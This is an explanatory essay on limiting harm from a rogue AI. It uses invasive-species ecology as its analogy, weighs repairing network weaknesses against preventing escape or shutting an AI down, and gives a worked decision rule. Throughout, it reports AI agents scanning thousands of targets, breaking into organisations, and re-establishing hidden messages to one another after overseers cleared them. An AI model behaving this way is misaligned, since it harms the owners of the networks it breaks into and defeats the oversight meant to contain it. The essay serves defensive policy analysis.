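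AI can also look for weaknesses deliberately. Grass seed lands wherever the wind or a farmer puts it. Fire ant queens seek out disturbed ground, but each one lands in only a few places. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a single AI agent scanned about 9,000 targets.

If 1 network in 1,000 has a flaw that an AI can exploit, an AI that tries 9,000 networks chosen at random should expect to get into about nine. Even if owners made these flaws ten times rarer, the AI would still have a 59% chance of getting into at least one. An AI that depends completely on human-made weaknesses could therefore do almost as much harm as one that doesn't, unless nearly every network is well defended or the weak ones don't give access to anything important.

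Defenders can use the same ability, whereas invasive plants don't help land managers find the ground the plants are about to invade. When AISI had AI models search a test version of its own research platform, the models found a previously unknown mistake in its cloud settings that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

The agents at OpenAI also changed their surroundings in ways that helped later agents, as some invaders do. They left messages for one another on a shared server, so a stuck agent could start from what others had discovered. Rebuilding the server cleared the messages, but within days the agents found another way to post them. An agent that fails to break in could still help later ones if it leaves behind a stolen password, much as failed introductions can help later ones in the model by Gonzalez and colleagues.

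The largest difference may be how quickly AI's abilities change. A river manager can assume that next year's bass will have much the same abilities as this year's, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy and its successors succeeded in every run they finished. Network defences that stop one model may not stop the next, so a finding that AI depends on human-made weaknesses holds only for the models and defences tested.

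## Repairing weaknesses or removing the AI: two ways to limit harm

Managers at Fossil Creek both restored the river's flow and removed the non-native fish. People could likewise limit the harm from a rogue AI by repairing the weaknesses it would exploit, or by keeping it from escaping and shutting it down if it does. They have to divide their effort between these approaches before they know whether the AI would be a driver, a passenger or a back-seat driver.

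### Repairing what an AI could exploit

Bernardi and colleagues made an early case for repair in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They call a society resilient to AI if it can repeatedly assess the risks that AI creates or worsens, identify possible responses, and carry out suitable ones while measuring whether they work. They thought this would be especially hard with AI because it changes quickly and can cause harm indirectly.

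The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of such responses, including DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Others are keeping people involved in important decisions and planning how to respond to cyberattacks. The report treats these measures as an extra layer of defence in case developers' own safeguards fail, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

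Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, want resilience to be central to national strategy. Jackson (2026) makes that case for the United States in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for measures that would help the country avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. They say their strategy does not involve slowing AI down.

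Repairing weaknesses works only if the harm depends on weaknesses people can find and fix in time. It doesn't require knowing which AI will attack or why. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI would work whether the AI had escaped its developers or was obeying a criminal. It is very uncertain whether such defences can be built, but more modest ones also protect against different kinds of attacker. A hospital that secures its network is safer from ordinary thieves even if no rogue AI ever appears.

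Other repairs reduce the damage after an attack succeeds. If an AI wipes a hospital's records, a backup kept off the network can turn a permanent loss into a few days of disruption. Depending less on single systems also helps. If 20 hospitals all use the same records software, one flaw could shut down all of them, whereas the same flaw would shut down only five if the hospitals were split evenly among four products. But an attacker would then have four products to search for flaws, so the chance that at least one hospital suffers an attack may go up.

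AI can speed up the repairs. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that Bernardi and colleagues recommended "AI-enhanced cyber defence", which now exists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and suggested fixes to its developer, Mozilla, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also wrote 948 working attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

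A fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), using GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once the researchers had set up the experiment, each attack cost about $1,000. They allowed the model 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12 hours.

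Publishing the fixes was only part of the problem, because the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, which failed, but they warn that a better model or better instructions might have succeeded.

Attackers may not need to see the fix to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI tool designed to turn fixes into attacks.

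Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, and delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week. Equipment in a power station or hospital is often much harder to update, because someone may have to switch it off first. Repairs are therefore likely to be slowest in some of the places where a failure would do the most harm.

### How long defenders have

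The time available for repair depends partly on how quickly dangerous abilities spread. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and needs in order to run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on computers they control, while developers of open-weight models publish theirs. During the open-weight lag, the delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one, defenders have time to fix weaknesses that the closed model can exploit.

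By one estimate, open-weight models lag closed ones by about three months across a broad range of abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score as a closed model from 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

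The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, might be better at this kind of work, so the lag may have shortened since. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the lag grew after July.

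If the lag is six to seven months, the hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 would appear in an open-weight model in October or November. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump that large. But a hospital that began replacing its equipment in April would have been unwise to count on more than a few months.

Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model before its public release. Ament and colleagues mention two such programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Raschka notes that companies may have private models that reach a given score before any public model does, so defenders could start earlier than the published lag suggests.

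Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them. People can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and run it where no one can monitor it. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model that attacked Firefox, had few safeguards. It refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Deleting one copy leaves others that can be copied again, much as killing the bass below a dam leaves bass in the reservoir that can restock the river. After the release, repairing weaknesses is the main way left to reduce the harm the model can do.

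The lag gives no protection from an AI that escapes from a leading developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so Hugging Face's security team did not have months to prepare for models like them. Repairs made only after a dangerous model becomes public would come too late in such a case.

### Preventing an escape, and shutting a rogue AI down

Prevention and removal assume that if the AI were absent, nobody else would do the same damage. Prevention acts before an escape. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better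 AI.

The speed limit would be a waiting period between finishing a powerful model and using it to improve later ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

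The gap between 14 days and 60 shows the main weakness of voluntary prevention. A company that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, whose model could still escape. A law could bind both, but it would be hard to pass. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes an early 2025 survey of 24 American experts, who doubted that most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered were feasible or desirable. Their doubts grew over three rounds of questions. Some may have changed their minds since the break-ins of 2026.

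A badly written law could also make removal harder. In October, AI safety advocates said a leaked bill from Anthropic would do this, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports some of Amodei's proposals but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a model could pass every required test and still be dangerous.

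Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily give defenders more time either. Suppose a closed model is due on 1 January and an open-weight model will match it 93 days later. If the company delays the closed model by 42 days and the open-weight model stays on schedule, defenders who have to wait for the release get only 51 days with it before the open-weight model arrives. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause helps defenders most if they can use the models while it lasts.

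If prevention fails, someone has to notice the rogue AI and work out where it is running. Anthropic contacted organisations that its models had broken into, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most pressing needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

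An AI confined to a few known data centres is comparatively easy to stop because the authorities can cut the power. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do about one that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI needs. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. The pulse might leave the AI running while destroying the power grid that people need to fight it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

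Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but would still disrupt banking, emergency services and much else. It would also require control over organisations in many countries, and a capable AI might find other ways to send messages. At best the shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs, either to delete the rogue AI or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer compares the second kind to introducing an invasive pest. The rosy wolfsnail, which people brought to Pacific islands to control another introduced snail, is a good reason for caution. Vermeer warns that the programs could also get out of control and concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. Prevention is therefore much more valuable than a plan to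 remove the AI later.

### A decision rule

In the earlier example, criminals broke into 30 of every 100 weakly defended networks each year and 2 of every 100 hardened ones, and a rogue AI could raise the number to 80. Repair means hardening all 100 networks. Removal means preventing the AI's escape or shutting it down before it attacks. The table shows the number of break-ins.

| Role of the rogue AI | Neither | Repair only | Removal only | Both |
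|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 30 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Back-seat driver | 80 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Driver | 80 | 80 | 30 | 2 |

Repairing weaknesses is better if the AI is a passenger or a back-seat driver, and removing the AI is better if it is a driver. Removal alone never gets the number below 30, because the networks are still weak and criminals still attack them. Clearing an invasive plant can be just as disappointing if other alien species take its place.

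Nobody knows which row is right. Let p be the probability that the AI is a driver. The expected number of break-ins with repair alone is

80p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 78p

With removal alone it is 30. If the two strategies cost the same and people can afford only one, they should choose repair as long as p is below about 36%.

That threshold depends heavily on how much harm a driver would do. If a driver would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary break-ins instead of 80, the threshold falls to about 3%, so someone who thinks a driver is unlikely could still reasonably put prevention first. The threshold rises if removal often fails. With the original numbers, if removal works only half the time and the AI is certain to be either a driver or a back-seat driver, repair is better until p reaches about 68%.

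Doing both is best if people can afford it. If removing the AI succeeds, also repairing the weaknesses prevents another 28 break-ins, whichever model is right. Removing the AI when the weaknesses are already being repaired prevents an expected 78p more break-ins, or about 8 if p is 10%. When people don't know which model is right, each measure is worth adding to the other unless it costs more than the harm it would prevent.

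Unlike the repairs in the example, real repairs will miss some networks, and an AI can search for those. This strengthens the case for prevention, at least until the repairs are done.

### Where the ecological evidence does not carry over

In the studies that Prior and colleagues reviewed, eradicating an invader worked no better than removing at least 90% of it. Treating 90% removal as enough would be dangerous with AI. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies and a response team deletes 99% of them. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week, each as capable as the original.

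Habitat repair can also reduce the number of invaders, while securing software mostly keeps an AI out. At Putah Creek, most of the alien fish could not dominate the upper creek once the flow had changed. An AI that fails to enter a hardened network can keep running elsewhere and try again, perhaps after someone has improved it. Hardening reduces the number of copies of the AI only if it depends on stolen computing power.

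If a new flow schedule doesn't help the native fish, river managers can try another the following year. Trial and error also works for small AI incidents like those of 2026, but people might not get a second attempt with an AI capable of a global catastrophe. This is a reason to spend more on prevention than the ecological record alone would justify.

Ecology can't provide a value for p either. Predators introduced to islands have often been drivers, and invasive grasses may often be passengers, but estimating how likely a rogue AI is to be a driver requires evidence about AI itself.
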